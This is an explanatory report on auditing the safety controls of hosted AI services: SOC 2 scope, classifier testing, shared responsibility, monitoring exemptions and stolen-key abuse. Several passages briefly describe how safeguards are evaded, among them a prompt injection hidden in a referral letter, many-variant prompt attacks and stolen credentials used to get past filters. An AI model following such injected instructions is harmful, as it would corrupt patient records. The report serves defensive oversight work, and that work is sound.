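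Both logs could also miss the same traffic, because an internal tool or an old connection might reach the model without going through the gateway. The auditor therefore needs a count from another source. Billing records are a good candidate, because the host has a commercial reason to record every request it charges for. The model servers' own count of answers would also include free and internal use. Since all these records are digital, the auditor can compare them for the whole year instead of sampling days. Before relying on the result, the auditor would have to establish that staff can't edit or delete entries unnoticed.

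Alert reviews can also be tested with a mix of automated checks and human judgment. A program can calculate the review delay for every alert, but only a person can tell whether the reviewer did more than click "close". The auditor might read 25 cases and check whether the reviewer recorded a reason that refers to the content. With the host's consent, the auditor could also open an account that behaves like the thief in the hospital example and see whether anyone notices. That would give some evidence of whether the reviews catch misuse, but only from a single attempt.

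The control in the account row is also hard to test fully, because the auditor can search new accounts for a suspended customer's company number, payment card or address only within the host's own records. If the developer suspended the customer on its direct service, the host may not know about it. Incident response can't be tested on real cases in a year without incidents. The auditor can inspect a drill to confirm that staff have practised the plan, but should then state that no incident occurred, so that readers don't mistake the lack of a test for a pass.

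### Measuring the classifier

A held-out test set is a collection of requests that the people who build and adjust a classifier never see. If they have seen the requests, a good score may mean only that the classifier was tuned to those requests. Because the host and developer are separate, the host can write the set and keep it from the developer. The auditor can check who has opened the files. It should also ask how often the host replaces old requests, because attackers' methods change.

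Suppose the set has 2,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of four categories, and the classifier blocks 1,940, for an overall rate of 97%. If 45 of the 60 misses are in the chemical-weapons category, the classifier lets through 9% of those requests and 1% across the other three categories. A criterion that mentions only the overall rate would fail the test of completeness, since it leaves out a fact that would change most readers' conclusion.

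The rate of wrong blocks matters too. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on the harmful requests, so the test set also needs ordinary ones. For the hospital group, these should include clinical notes on overdoses, poisonings and infections. If the classifier wrongly blocks 30 of 10,000 such notes, the rate is 0.3%, and at that rate a hospital group that writes 6,000 notes a day would have 18 wrongly blocked. The host can lower one error rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other, so a limit on one is of little use without a limit on the other.

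Labelling requires judgment. The host might have two qualified people label each request separately and a third settle disagreements. An auditor with a specialist on the team could relabel a sample and report how often its labels matched the host's. KPMG lists the engagement team's competence among the AI matters that SOC auditors need to consider, and competence would be an obvious weak point here, since few accountants can grade a chemistry answer. But some firms already sell wider AI assurance services. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes model validation testing, in which firms evaluate whether AI systems meet specific performance criteria.

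Outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, usually try to defeat a safeguard, then describe how much skilled work it took, whether one trick got answers to many harmful questions, and whether those answers were any good. This is closer to what an attacker does than sending a fixed set of requests, so it is more relevant evidence, but it is harder to measure consistently. One team may need five hours to break a classifier and an equally competent team fifty, depending on what each thinks of first. An accountant would struggle to base an opinion on such a figure but could report it as a finding, provided the report includes the testers' skills, time and access.

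### Which kind of engagement fits

A SOC 1 report is unsuitable for nearly all of these controls because it is limited to customers' financial reporting, according to AICPA's (2025) description of its guide. For example, a thief who gets help with malicious software does not change any figure in the hospital group's accounts. Billing codes taken from the assistant's notes are the exception, and KPMG accepts that AI may be relevant to customers' financial reporting.

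An ordinary SOC 2 examination can cover several of the controls in the table. Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024) points to existing criteria for access, software changes, suppliers and monitoring, including monitoring an AI system for abuse. Access to weights, release approvals and version matching fit these criteria easily if the host's commitments cover them. But Schellman also says the SOC 2 categories don't necessarily cover safety, bias, fairness or responsible use. Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026) reports that the AICPA has proposed new criteria that touch on prompt manipulation and model monitoring, but they would apply only to engagements starting from the end of 2027.

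For now, the host could commission a SOC 2+, in which the auditor also tests the company against another framework and puts the results in the same table. Schellman suggests using the 38 controls in an annex to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. These cover areas such as impact assessments and data. The hospital group's security staff would get one document in a format they know, but most of the added evidence would concern process. To include the classifier's failure rate, the host would have to add criteria that set one.

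A separate examination would not be limited to the SOC categories. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the attestation standards have special sections for prospective and pro forma financial information, compliance, and the controls behind a SOC 1. None of these covers AI safety, so the accountant would work under the general sections, 105 and 205, or under ISAE 3000 outside the United States. The Center for Audit Quality says an examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The report can be public if the criteria are available to everyone. It doesn't have to include a table of tests, so the host and its customers should agree in advance that it will.

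Accountants use the narrower section on compliance to report on whether a company has met the requirements of a law or a contract. A developer that requires every host to store traffic and review flagged content could ask each host for such a report. The report would show whether the host had kept to those terms, but not whether the terms were enough.

Under the American standards, either the host or the accountant can do the measuring. *Appendix B Definitions of Terms*, a glossary to those standards, lists the assertion-based examination as one of four types of attestation engagement. In this type, the host measures its classifier and asserts, for example, that the failure rate is below 2%, and the accountant gathers evidence on that assertion. In another type, the direct examination, the accountant measures the subject against the criteria. That would suit a sceptical reader, since the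 host's staff would not produce the number. The Journal of Accountancy notes that direct examinations are unavailable for subjects whose own section of the standards requires the assertion-based kind. This rules them out for SOC 1 but leaves them possible for a classifier.

Accountants can also provide less than an examination. *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a chapter in a practitioners' guide, lists two other levels of service, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. A review gives only limited assurance, and the American standards don't allow one on internal control, so reviews can't be used for most of the controls in the table. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out steps that the client has accepted as appropriate and reports the findings without an opinion. For example, the accountant might report sending 3,000 specified requests to the live service on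 2 June, of which the service blocked 2,940.

This leaves the reader to decide what failure rate is acceptable, which nobody has settled, and whether the procedures were the right ones. A host could choose an easy test set, and if two hosts used different sets, their figures would not be comparable. The hospital group's purchasing staff may well assume that a report on an accountant's letterhead means the host passed.

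| Engagement | Yardstick | What the reader gets | Where it fits in the table of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Control objectives relevant to customers' financial reporting | Opinion; tests and results in a Type 2 report | Nowhere, except where AI output feeds the accounts |
| SOC 2 | Trust Services Criteria and the host's commitments | Same | Weights, releases, version matching and incidents; others if the host has committed to them |
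| SOC 2 with added criteria | The same, plus another suitable framework | Same | All process rows; classifier performance if the added criteria set a limit |
| Separate examination under AT-C 205 or ISAE 3000 | Criteria chosen for the subject | Opinion; tests only if the parties want them | Any row with suitable criteria |
| Agreed-upon procedures | None for an opinion; the client accepts the steps | Findings, no opinion | Classifier performance and outside attacks |

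Some AI evaluators are not accountants, and a document's label doesn't reliably show whether an accountant did the evaluation. A November 2025 article in the Journal of Accountancy predicts that AI evaluations will resemble SOC engagements in some respects, whatever they are called. An executive quoted in the article says that Caseware, an audit-software company, prefers the term "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

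For the hospital example, I would put the process rows in a SOC 2 with added criteria and attach a separate examination or set of agreed-upon procedures for the classifier's results, repeated with each new version. One certificate for AI agents already divides the work in a similar way. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited to assess companies for that certificate, auditors review code, configuration and logs while the certifying company sends thousands of adversarial prompts.

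### Looking for safety controls in a provider's report

Model developers and cloud hosts tend to list their audit reports on a public trust page and to release the SOC 2 report itself on request, under a confidentiality agreement. The list normally gives the type of report, and often the categories and services in scope, so customers can use it to rule out reports that do not cover what they need. It does not show which controls the auditor tested, so customers cannot tell from a SOC 2 badge beside an AI service whether anyone has examined the service's classifier.

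The quickest check is which categories the audit covers. Security and confidentiality concern whether a stranger can read the hospital group's transcripts. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, so it comes closest to covering the quality of a clinical note. Schellman considers it very pertinent to AI because it could cover monitoring for invented or corrupted output, but says it is among the categories companies include least often. If the audit leaves it out, the hospital group can ask why.

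A cloud host may list its whole model marketplace as one service, so the customer has to find its own model in the system description, check that the model existed during the period the report covers, and see whether the report carves out the developer. It can then search the table of tests for the classifier, abuse monitoring or account enforcement. If none of these appears, the opinion does not cover them, even if the auditor tested many other security controls.

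A provider's public wording gives some idea of what an auditor will find. For example, an auditor could test AWS's firmer statement about the Fable models by drawing a sample of Fable requests from the gateway's log, looking for the stored copy of each one and confirming that the automated check ran on it.

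## The controls customers of an AI service must run

Even a cloud host that passed every possible audit test would depend on its customers to run some of the controls. It cannot guard an access key stored on the application company's servers, and it does not know which doctor typed a request. Outsiders can't easily compare the customer controls in AI providers' SOC 2 reports, but the providers' public documentation describes at length how they divide the work with customers.

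### How providers divide the work

Cloud companies call the division of tasks between provider and customer shared responsibility. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* sorts the tasks into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and its built-in filters, and the provider typically secures the hosting environment and supplies the safety controls at this layer. The application layer connects the model to a company's data and software, and includes the choice of data sources and plug-ins. The usage layer covers what people do with the result, including rules on acceptable use and human oversight. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though the provider may offer the customer a setting that affects it.

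The controls a customer must run depend on what it buys. The hospital group buys a finished product, so its controls are mostly in the usage layer. The application company rents a model and builds on it, so it must also run controls in the application layer. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products because these leave them the least to run. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning is sound.

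Such pages mix customer controls with general advice. For example, Microsoft advises customers to teach their staff about convincing fake text and video, but none of Microsoft's controls depend on customers doing this. The pages also describe who does what only in general terms, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix of AI controls assigns an owner to each control.

Usage policies give providers grounds to act against misuse, but they don't prevent it. Microsoft requires customers who use Grok models on its Foundry marketplace to follow the acceptable use policy of the models' developer, xAI, and gives xAI the right to enforce it. Both firms therefore have grounds to act against a customer who breaks the policy, and a company that signed a contract only with Microsoft may have to answer to xAI too.

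### Nine controls for the application company

The table lists the controls that a host's report could assume the application company runs. The selection is illustrative, and no standard prescribes it.

| Control | What it does | Host control that depends on it | Evidence the company should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of access keys | Keeps outsiders off the account | Account limits, monitoring and suspension, which treat whoever holds the key as the customer | List of keys with an owner for each; records of replacements; spending alerts |
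| End-user identifiers | Show which user sent each request, without a name | Blocking one abuser without cutting off the whole account | The rule that creates identifiers; a sample traced back to real people |
| Instructions and tool permissions | Confine the model to clinical notes and limit what it can read or change | Filters, which judge content but don't know what the task allows | Dated versions with approvals; results of attempts to exceed the limits |
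| Filter settings | Keep adjustable filters on and strict enough | The safety classifier | Exported settings for every period; a reason for each change |
| Testing in its own use | Finds errors that general tests miss | The host's evaluations, which cover the model and not the product | Test cases, results and fixes |
| Human review of important outputs | Catches wrong drafts before anyone acts on them | None, unless the host promises accuracy | Drafts alongside signed notes; rechecks of a sample |
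| Logging | Allows the company to reconstruct a request later | Investigations that continue after the host deletes its copy | The logs; a record of who opened them; a daily match with the host's usage figures |
| Pinning and retesting model versions | Prevents an unannounced change of model | Notices about new and retiring versions | Version in each log entry; test results from before each switch |
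| Incident reporting | Tells the host about theft or misuse it can't see | Incident response and account suspension | Timeline of each incident; proof that the contact details work |

Human review of the draft notes belongs in the application company's report, because the company sells a documentation tool and its promise of usable notes depends on someone correcting the drafts. Most hosts' reports would not include it, because a host that promises only to run a model and filter its traffic can do both even if no doctor reads the notes.

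Providers sometimes only recommend a control that they assume customers run. For example, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that customers send a code for each end user. Customers create the code by hashing the username or email address, so that OpenAI does not learn who the person is. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the code allows OpenAI to block one person instead of the customer's whole organisation. Customers can also direct OpenAI's warnings about a code to their own investigators. Without these codes, one doctor's request for malicious software could lead OpenAI to block the application company's whole account, leaving every hospital on it without its documentation assistant. A host that promises its customers targeted blocking should require the codes.

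Application companies that use several developers' models can pass the codes through an intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hospital email addresses follow a pattern, so anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match among the codes. The application company can prevent outsiders from doing this by mixing a secret value into each hash.

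Tool permissions matter most when the model can act. Microsoft advises care with AI agents whose actions are irreversible or highly consequential, and lists healthcare among the areas of concern. An assistant might read a referral letter with a hidden instruction to delete a patient's penicillin allergy from the record. A safety classifier that looks for weapons or malicious software is unlikely to flag that instruction. But if the assistant has permission only to save drafts, it can't delete the allergy even if the model follows the instruction.

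A doctor's signature on a drafted note is weak evidence of review, because a doctor can sign 30 notes in two minutes at the end of a shift. The share of drafts that doctors correct is more informative. If it fell from 12% in January to 1% in June, either the assistant improved or doctors stopped reading the drafts. A second clinician could find out which by checking a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

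The company needs its own logs because providers delete theirs. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and Anthropic generally deletes traffic to its Covered Models after a similar period. An investigator who begins looking into a June theft in September will probably find no record of it at the provider. A useful log entry records the time, the identifier, the model version, the filter's result and any tool actions. It can omit the transcript if the patient's record already contains it.

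Pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, rather than a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. It works only while the provider offers that version. Pinning doesn't freeze the safety filter, so the application company should rerun its tests on a schedule as well as before switching versions.

### Microsoft's copyright commitment

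Customers usually have little to lose by skipping a control on a supplier's list until something goes wrong. Microsoft, however, makes some controls a condition of legal protection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it agrees to defend customers against certain claims that a model's output infringes someone else's rights. Customers who can configure the service get this protection only if they have met the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

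Suppose the application company built its assistant on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, and Microsoft treated drafting notes as writing assistance. The company would have to do the following:

1. Include an instruction that directs the model not to infringe copyright.
2. Test its product for output that reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant continuing problem and keep the report.
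3. Set the filter for protected text to block matches, because merely labelling them is not enough for this use.
4. Set the filter for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, to block as well.

If the company later asks Microsoft to defend it, it must prove that it met the conditions and hand over the test report. It needs a history of its settings, because a screenshot of today's settings can't prove what they were when a note was written last year. In a faster mode, the user receives text before the filter checks it, and Microsoft doesn't cover text that the filter later flags. Customers normally get six months to adopt a new condition, unless it comes with a new service or model. These conditions don't apply to Microsoft's Copilot products, whose safety systems customers can't change.

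Few lists of customer controls are this precise. Each condition specifies a setting or document, an effective date and what the customer must be able to produce. An auditor could test most of them without asking for clarification, although people could disagree about what counts as "significant" reproduction.

Nobody checks the settings in advance, though. A company that never faces a copyright claim could leave the filters off for years, and the commitment would give Microsoft no reason to find out. The incentive also affects only customers who want the benefit. A host could offer similar terms for safety, for example by refunding fraudulent charges only to customers who had set a spending limit. That would motivate a careless company, but not someone who rents a model to write malicious software and doesn't expect such protection.

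### When a customer gets an exemption from monitoring

Many customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to keep their traffic from a provider's staff. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring if they handle highly sensitive data, don't want its staff to read their prompts, or have no right to allow it.

OpenAI offers approved customers two such exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention. Both keep the customer's content out of monitoring logs, which may otherwise contain prompts, answers and the classifier's results. Zero Data Retention also stops some features from storing conversations. In return, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies and for complying with any legal duty to moderate or report content.

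Automated filters still check each request as it passes, and OpenAI still scans images and retains suspected child sexual abuse material for manual review. But the provider can no longer compare requests over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A reviewer with the whole series would recognize an attack that a filter judging each request separately would treat as several hundred minor incidents. Microsoft likewise warns that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the traffic.

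 Microsoft also expects customers to be ready to answer its notices of possible abuse if they want to avoid an interruption of service.

A customer may get an exemption for reasons that have little to do with monitoring. To store data in any region outside the United States, an OpenAI customer needs approval for one of these controls. In Australia or Britain, for example, it must have Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention. In Europe it can also choose arrangements under which OpenAI keeps some content for safety checks. A hospital that insists on local storage may therefore remove its traffic from the provider's logs without considering abuse.

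Providers are now trying to restore the lost control without holding customers' content again. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across requests while the content stays under the customer's control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the scheme that keeps monitoring data in the customer's cloud account.

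| Arrangement | Who keeps the content | Who looks for patterns across requests | Who investigates an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| OpenAI's Zero Data Retention alone | Nobody, unless the customer logs it | The customer, if anyone | The customer |
| The same with Private Safety Processing | Customer | OpenAI's software | The customer, who sees the details; OpenAI sees the category and severity and can act on the account |
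| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer, if it chooses its own storage | Anthropic's software | The customer's staff |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that security teams are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. An application company with five engineers may not have anyone to read alerts on a Sunday.

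Exemptions from abuse monitoring complicate a host's audit report. Suppose a host states that it monitors accounts for abuse, but 40 of its 500 application companies are exempt. Those 40 might send more than half of the traffic. The host's description should therefore give the number of exempt accounts and their share of traffic, and list monitoring by exempt customers as a customer control. Approving exemptions remains the host's control, and an auditor could sample the approvals to check whether the host reviewed each applicant's monitoring before switching off its own. Exempt customers should keep the approval, their detection rules and a record of how they responded to each alert.

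The application company can't treat an exemption as permanent. OpenAI may withdraw it for particular models and customers with written notice, and in some cases may have staff review flagged content when it investigates severe risks. Anthropic's temporary exemption for its Fable models covers a customer's own internal applications, and companies that sell products built on Claude can extend it to their customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic. Files uploaded through one of Anthropic's interfaces also stay there until the customer deletes them, even under a zero-retention agreement. If the assistant uploads recordings that way, the hospital group's patients have less privacy than the contract suggests.

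### When outsiders steal a customer's key

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over abuse of its AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members of the network collected custom ­ers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter the customers' accounts, altered what the services could do and sold access to others. The network also gave buyers instructions for making harmful content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

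These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they describe failures by both customers and Microsoft. Customers had left their credentials where strangers could find them, and the strangers then got past Microsoft's safeguards. Microsoft's amended complaint (2025) also describes software designed for Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so the problem was not confined to one host.

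By 2026 the trade in stolen AI access had grown. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) calls the theft of access to large language models "LLMJacking". Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports from the same research that one thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. The thief supplied a service that sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. Google's analysts infer from the price that the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

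That is about $2 a call and at least $125,000 an hour. If the application company compared its own log with the host's usage figures every night, it would discover the theft after the money had gone. An hourly comparison would still allow a loss of more than $100,000, which could ruin a small firm. Thieves can also go much faster. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from May 2026 in which the security firm CrowdStrike counted nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed the attacker. Only a limit set beforehand works at that speed. The customer chooses the limit and the host enforces it, so they share the control.

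One group of intruders tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, according to Help Net Security, and others created extra accounts so that they could return, including one disguised as an internal billing tool. Replacing the stolen key would not shut out an intruder who had created a second account, so the application company should review its list of accounts whenever it replaces a key after a theft.

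The CrowdStrike case also shows that an attacker with enough permissions can complete approval steps meant for the customer, even though a host might count those steps as a check on who uses its models. The attacker could not reach the models at first, but it gained wider permissions and used the cloud service's administrative console to complete the access requirements in the victim's name.

Identifiers don't solve this problem, because a thief who calls the host directly can leave them out or invent them. But if the host expects identifiers, a sudden run of requests without them, or with ones the account has never used before, is a reason to look closer.

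A stolen key is more dangerous when the customer is exempt from monitoring. Anthropic says it retains data partly because stolen customer credentials are difficult to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Under a plain zero-retention agreement, the host can still see a jump in volume, but it might not notice a thief who stays close to the victim's normal volume. An exempt hospital's key may therefore be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary customer's.

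### Relying on a customer who may be the abuser

Some customers are careless with their keys, and others intend harm. A criminal can register a company, open an account and pay every invoice on time. The host can't count on such a customer to watch for misuse.

There is still a case for letting hosts rely on customers. A question about nerve agents may come from a poisons unit, which is better placed than the host to know that. Hosts that policed everything themselves would have to read far more patient data. Hosts can also choose which customers to trust. Microsoft allows modified filters or abuse monitoring only for customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. A fraudster with a new company is therefore unlikely to qualify. Large banks and hospitals already monitor their own staff and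 have regulators who ask about it.

The objection is that a supplier needs a reason to assume that customers run a control, and criminals cannot be expected to report themselves. Screening reduces the number of dishonest account holders but reveals little about their employees. If a bank's own engineer misuses the model, the alert goes to the engineer's colleagues, who may prefer to close it quietly. The victims are outsiders who will never learn of the alert. As the thefts show, anyone who steals a vetted customer's key also gains its privileges.

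Much of the disagreement disappears once the host states whom each control protects. The host can reasonably rely on the application company to guard its own keys, since the company pays for a theft, and to deal with a doctor who misuses the assistant. But it can't reasonably rely on the company to protect the public from the company itself. To test any objective that requires such protection, an auditor could disregard every customer control, assume that the account holder is dishonest, and ask whether the host's remaining controls would still give reasonable assurance.

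A host that filters each request, limits volume, verifies new customers and can suspend accounts may pass this test for common forms of abuse. It would have more trouble with abuse that shows only across many requests if warnings go only to someone who works for the account holder. For such abuse, OpenAI's design is easier to defend than one that alerts only the customer, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of the activity and can act without reading the content. However, OpenAI may suspend an honest laboratory on weak evidence, so the laboratory can choose to share its records when it appeals.

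### The application company between its host and its customers

The host expects the application company to run all nine controls. The company has to ask for similar versions of most of them in its own SOC 2 report, for the hospital group to run.

| Subject | What the application company does for the host | What the hospital group does for the application company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Guards the keys and sets spending limits | Removes the logins of doctors who leave; requires a second login step |
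| Identity | Sends a code for each doctor | Gives each doctor a separate login |
| Tools | Limits the assistant to saving drafts | Decides which staff may use it and for which kinds of note |
| Testing | Tests the product on every new model version | Tries it on its own specialties and languages before a wider launch |
| Review | Holds each note until a doctor signs it | Has doctors read and correct the drafts |
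| Incidents | Reports stolen keys and confirmed abuse | Reports dangerous errors and suspicious logins |

The hospital group can't control filter settings or model versions. It should ask the provider to promise notice before changing either, so that it can repeat its own trial.

A hospital that lets staff share logins can defeat the host's control for blocking individual users. If six nurses on a ward share one login, the application company sends the host one code for all of them. When one nurse misuses the assistant, the host's block cuts off all six, and nobody can tell from the logs who was responsible. The host's auditor would see a code on every request and record no deviation.

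Because the application company is in the middle, it also has an auditor who can test the customer's side, which the hospital group lacks. The host's auditor doesn't test custody of the keys because the host treats it as a customer control. For the application company, it is one of the company's own controls, so its service auditor can inspect the list of keys and sample the replacements. Reading that report would give the host some evidence for an assumption that it otherwise takes on trust. A host with thousands of small customers can't read a report from each, but it could require one from each company that wants an exemption from monitoring.

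### Deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make several of these controls legal duties for some customers. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If the hospital group operated in the EU, it would be the deployer of the documentation assistant, and the application company would be the provider. Article 26 lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems.

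| Duty of the deployer | Closest control in the list |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Tool permissions and settings |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it | Human review |
| Make sure that input data under its control are relevant and representative enough | Testing in its own use, in part |
| Monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use where necessary | Incident reporting |
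| Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Logging |

The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as ranking patients for emergency care. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. An assistant that only drafts notes probably falls into neither group. If the application company added suggested diagnoses in a software update, the assistant might become a medical device, and the hospital group could then face the 2028 duties.

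The legal list and the auditor's list have different purposes. The Act protects patients and others whether or not any supplier's control depends on the hospital. Its list for deployers therefore includes human oversight, which the cloud host could do without, and omits access keys and end-user codes. The two lists overlap most clearly on the duty to keep logs, where a hospital group that relied on a provider's 30-day copy would fall five months short of the Act's requirement.

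## The criteria now used to audit AI services

An auditor can check some of a customer's duties against the text of a law, such as the EU's AI Act, which will require deployers to keep logs for six months. No law requires most of the controls in the hospital example, so the auditor needs a published list of criteria instead. Several lists now exist for AI services. They differ in who writes them, who does the audit, whether they judge a whole organisation, one service or one AI agent, and whether anybody tests what the model does.

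### The Trust Services Criteria of 2017

Every SOC 2 examination uses the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which date from 2017. Of the 61 criteria, 33 are the common criteria, which make up the security category, and the other 28 belong to four optional categories. Seventeen of the common criteria follow a general framework for internal control that American companies also use for financial reporting. The other 16 cover access, detecting and responding to incidents, changes to systems, and risks from disruption and vendors.

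None of the 61 criteria is specific to AI, but many AI controls fit them. Baker Tilly suggests encrypting training data and restricting access to it, using only approved datasets, adding AI threats to the regular risk assessment, and planning for incidents in which someone compromises a model. A service auditor can test all of these controls in the usual way, but none of them shows how often a model gives a harmful answer.

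Under the 2017 criteria, four decisions by the cloud host in the hospital example largely determine what its SOC 2 report can show about safety. The host decides whether to include the model service in the system it describes, whether to include processing integrity, whether to promise customers anything about harmful requests and, if it does, what failure rate would break the promise. A host that leaves all of this out can still satisfy every common criterion.

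One of the criteria requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its vendors and business partners. This criterion applies to the application company even if its report carves out the host. Customers have no duties under the criteria.

### What a point of focus is

The AICPA lists several points of focus under each criterion. These describe features that controls meeting the criterion often have. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point, and that the company and its auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

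The criterion on changes, for example, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems. One of its points of focus concerns emergency changes. If the host forbids emergency changes to its safety classifier, it can ignore this point and still meet the criterion. If it allows them but has no procedure for them, the auditor will ask how it prevents an engineer from loosening the classifier without the usual approval by calling the change an emergency.

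Points of focus can still change what companies do. When the AICPA last revised its documents, it updated the points of focus and the guidance on system descriptions but not the criteria, according to EY (2022). EY still encouraged companies to consider whether their controls needed to change. Current reports therefore refer to the 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus, and the word "revised" in them doesn't mean that the criteria are new.

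### The October 2026 draft

The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group released a draft AI update to SOC 2 for comment in October 2026. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the draft is not binding until the AICPA approves it. Some commentary still treats the update as a prospect. Tevora, a security consultancy, describes the next version as a potential evolution of the framework and not a published replacement.

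The draft changes both the criteria and the points of focus beneath them. Umesh reports that it would combine overlapping concepts, remove criteria that are no longer needed, add requirements in areas that need more attention and make the wording consistent. The AI material, however, comes as points of focus, for which Umesh lists seven subjects. The questions beside them in the table illustrate the hospital example and do not come from the draft.

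| Subject of the new points of focus | A question it might prompt |
|---|---|
| AI governance | Who at the host may approve a change to the classifier's threshold? |
| Model monitoring | Would anyone have noticed in March that the classifier had stopped blocking requests? |
| Prompt manipulation | What can the assistant do if a referral letter contains a hidden instruction? |
| Data poisoning, the planting of misleading examples in training data | Where did the developer get the examples it used to retrain the classifier? |
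| Management of training data | Can patients' transcripts end up in a training set, and who would have to agree? |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | Can a later reader of the patient's record tell that software drafted the note? |
| Risks from automated decisions | Can the assistant change a record before a doctor has approved the change? |

An auditor who asked the question about monitoring would probably have found the gap in the hospital example. But the host could answer that it already meets the monitoring criterion by matching requests and verdicts daily, a check that would have missed the faulty threshold. One auditor might accept that answer and another might not, and the hospital group would see a clean opinion from each, even though they had done different amounts of work.

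There is still a reasonable case for putting AI into points of focus rather than criteria. SOC 2 also covers companies that use no AI, and a fixed criterion on prompt manipulation would make no sense for a firm that stores backup tapes. Techniques also change faster than the AICPA revises criteria, as the gap between 2017 and 2027 shows. A criterion that applied only to companies serving models would solve the first problem but not the second. As it stands, the draft gives careful auditors better questions to ask but does little to constrain the least careful hosts.

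Umesh's list does not include misuse by the customer. The closest item is prompt manipulation, which covers a person who uses prompts to get a model to break its rules. It does not cover a thief who plainly asks for help with malicious software and gets it because the classifier is off. That case would still depend on the host's commitments.

The new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and companies could adopt them early. If the host's auditor began a twelve-month examination on 1 January 2028 and needed eleven weeks after year-end to finish, as ContinuumCloud's auditor did, the hospital group would receive the report in March 2029. Until then, the group can ask whether the host intends to adopt the new criteria early.

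### The rules for the system description

A separate set of criteria governs what management must put in its description of the system. The AICPA opened a proposed update of these description criteria for comment in November 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This draft may matter more than the October one to a hospital trying to find out who runs a classifier, because the description has to show how the work is divided.

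The present description criteria date from 2018, with guidance revised in 2022, and there are nine. Management must describe:

1. the services it provides;
2. its main service commitments and system requirements;
3. the components of the system;
4. certain incidents;
5. the applicable Trust Services Criteria and the controls that meet them;
6. the customer controls it assumes;
7. its subservice organisations and, if it carves them out, the controls it assumes they run;
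8. any criteria that are not relevant, with reasons;
9. in a Type 2 report, significant changes during the period.

Each of these could reveal something useful about an AI service, but commitments limit several of them, most clearly the rule on incidents. Management has to disclose an incident if it resulted from controls that were badly designed or not working, or if it otherwise caused a significant failure to meet the commitments. If the host never promised to block anything and listed no control over the classifier on its machines, it can reasonably conclude that it has no incident to disclose, even though the classifier blocked nothing after March.

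The hospital group would learn more if the system description had to name each model family in scope, the firm that operates its safety filter, the firm that updates the filter and the share of traffic exempt from monitoring. Management could supply these facts without anyone agreeing on what a harmful answer is, and the present criteria don't forbid a host from including them now. KPMG already tells companies that AI may affect their system descriptions as well as their controls.

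### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association of cloud providers and their customers, addresses the division of work more directly. Its AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet that extends the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, shows which of the firms in an AI supply chain is responsible for each control. The first edition, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas.

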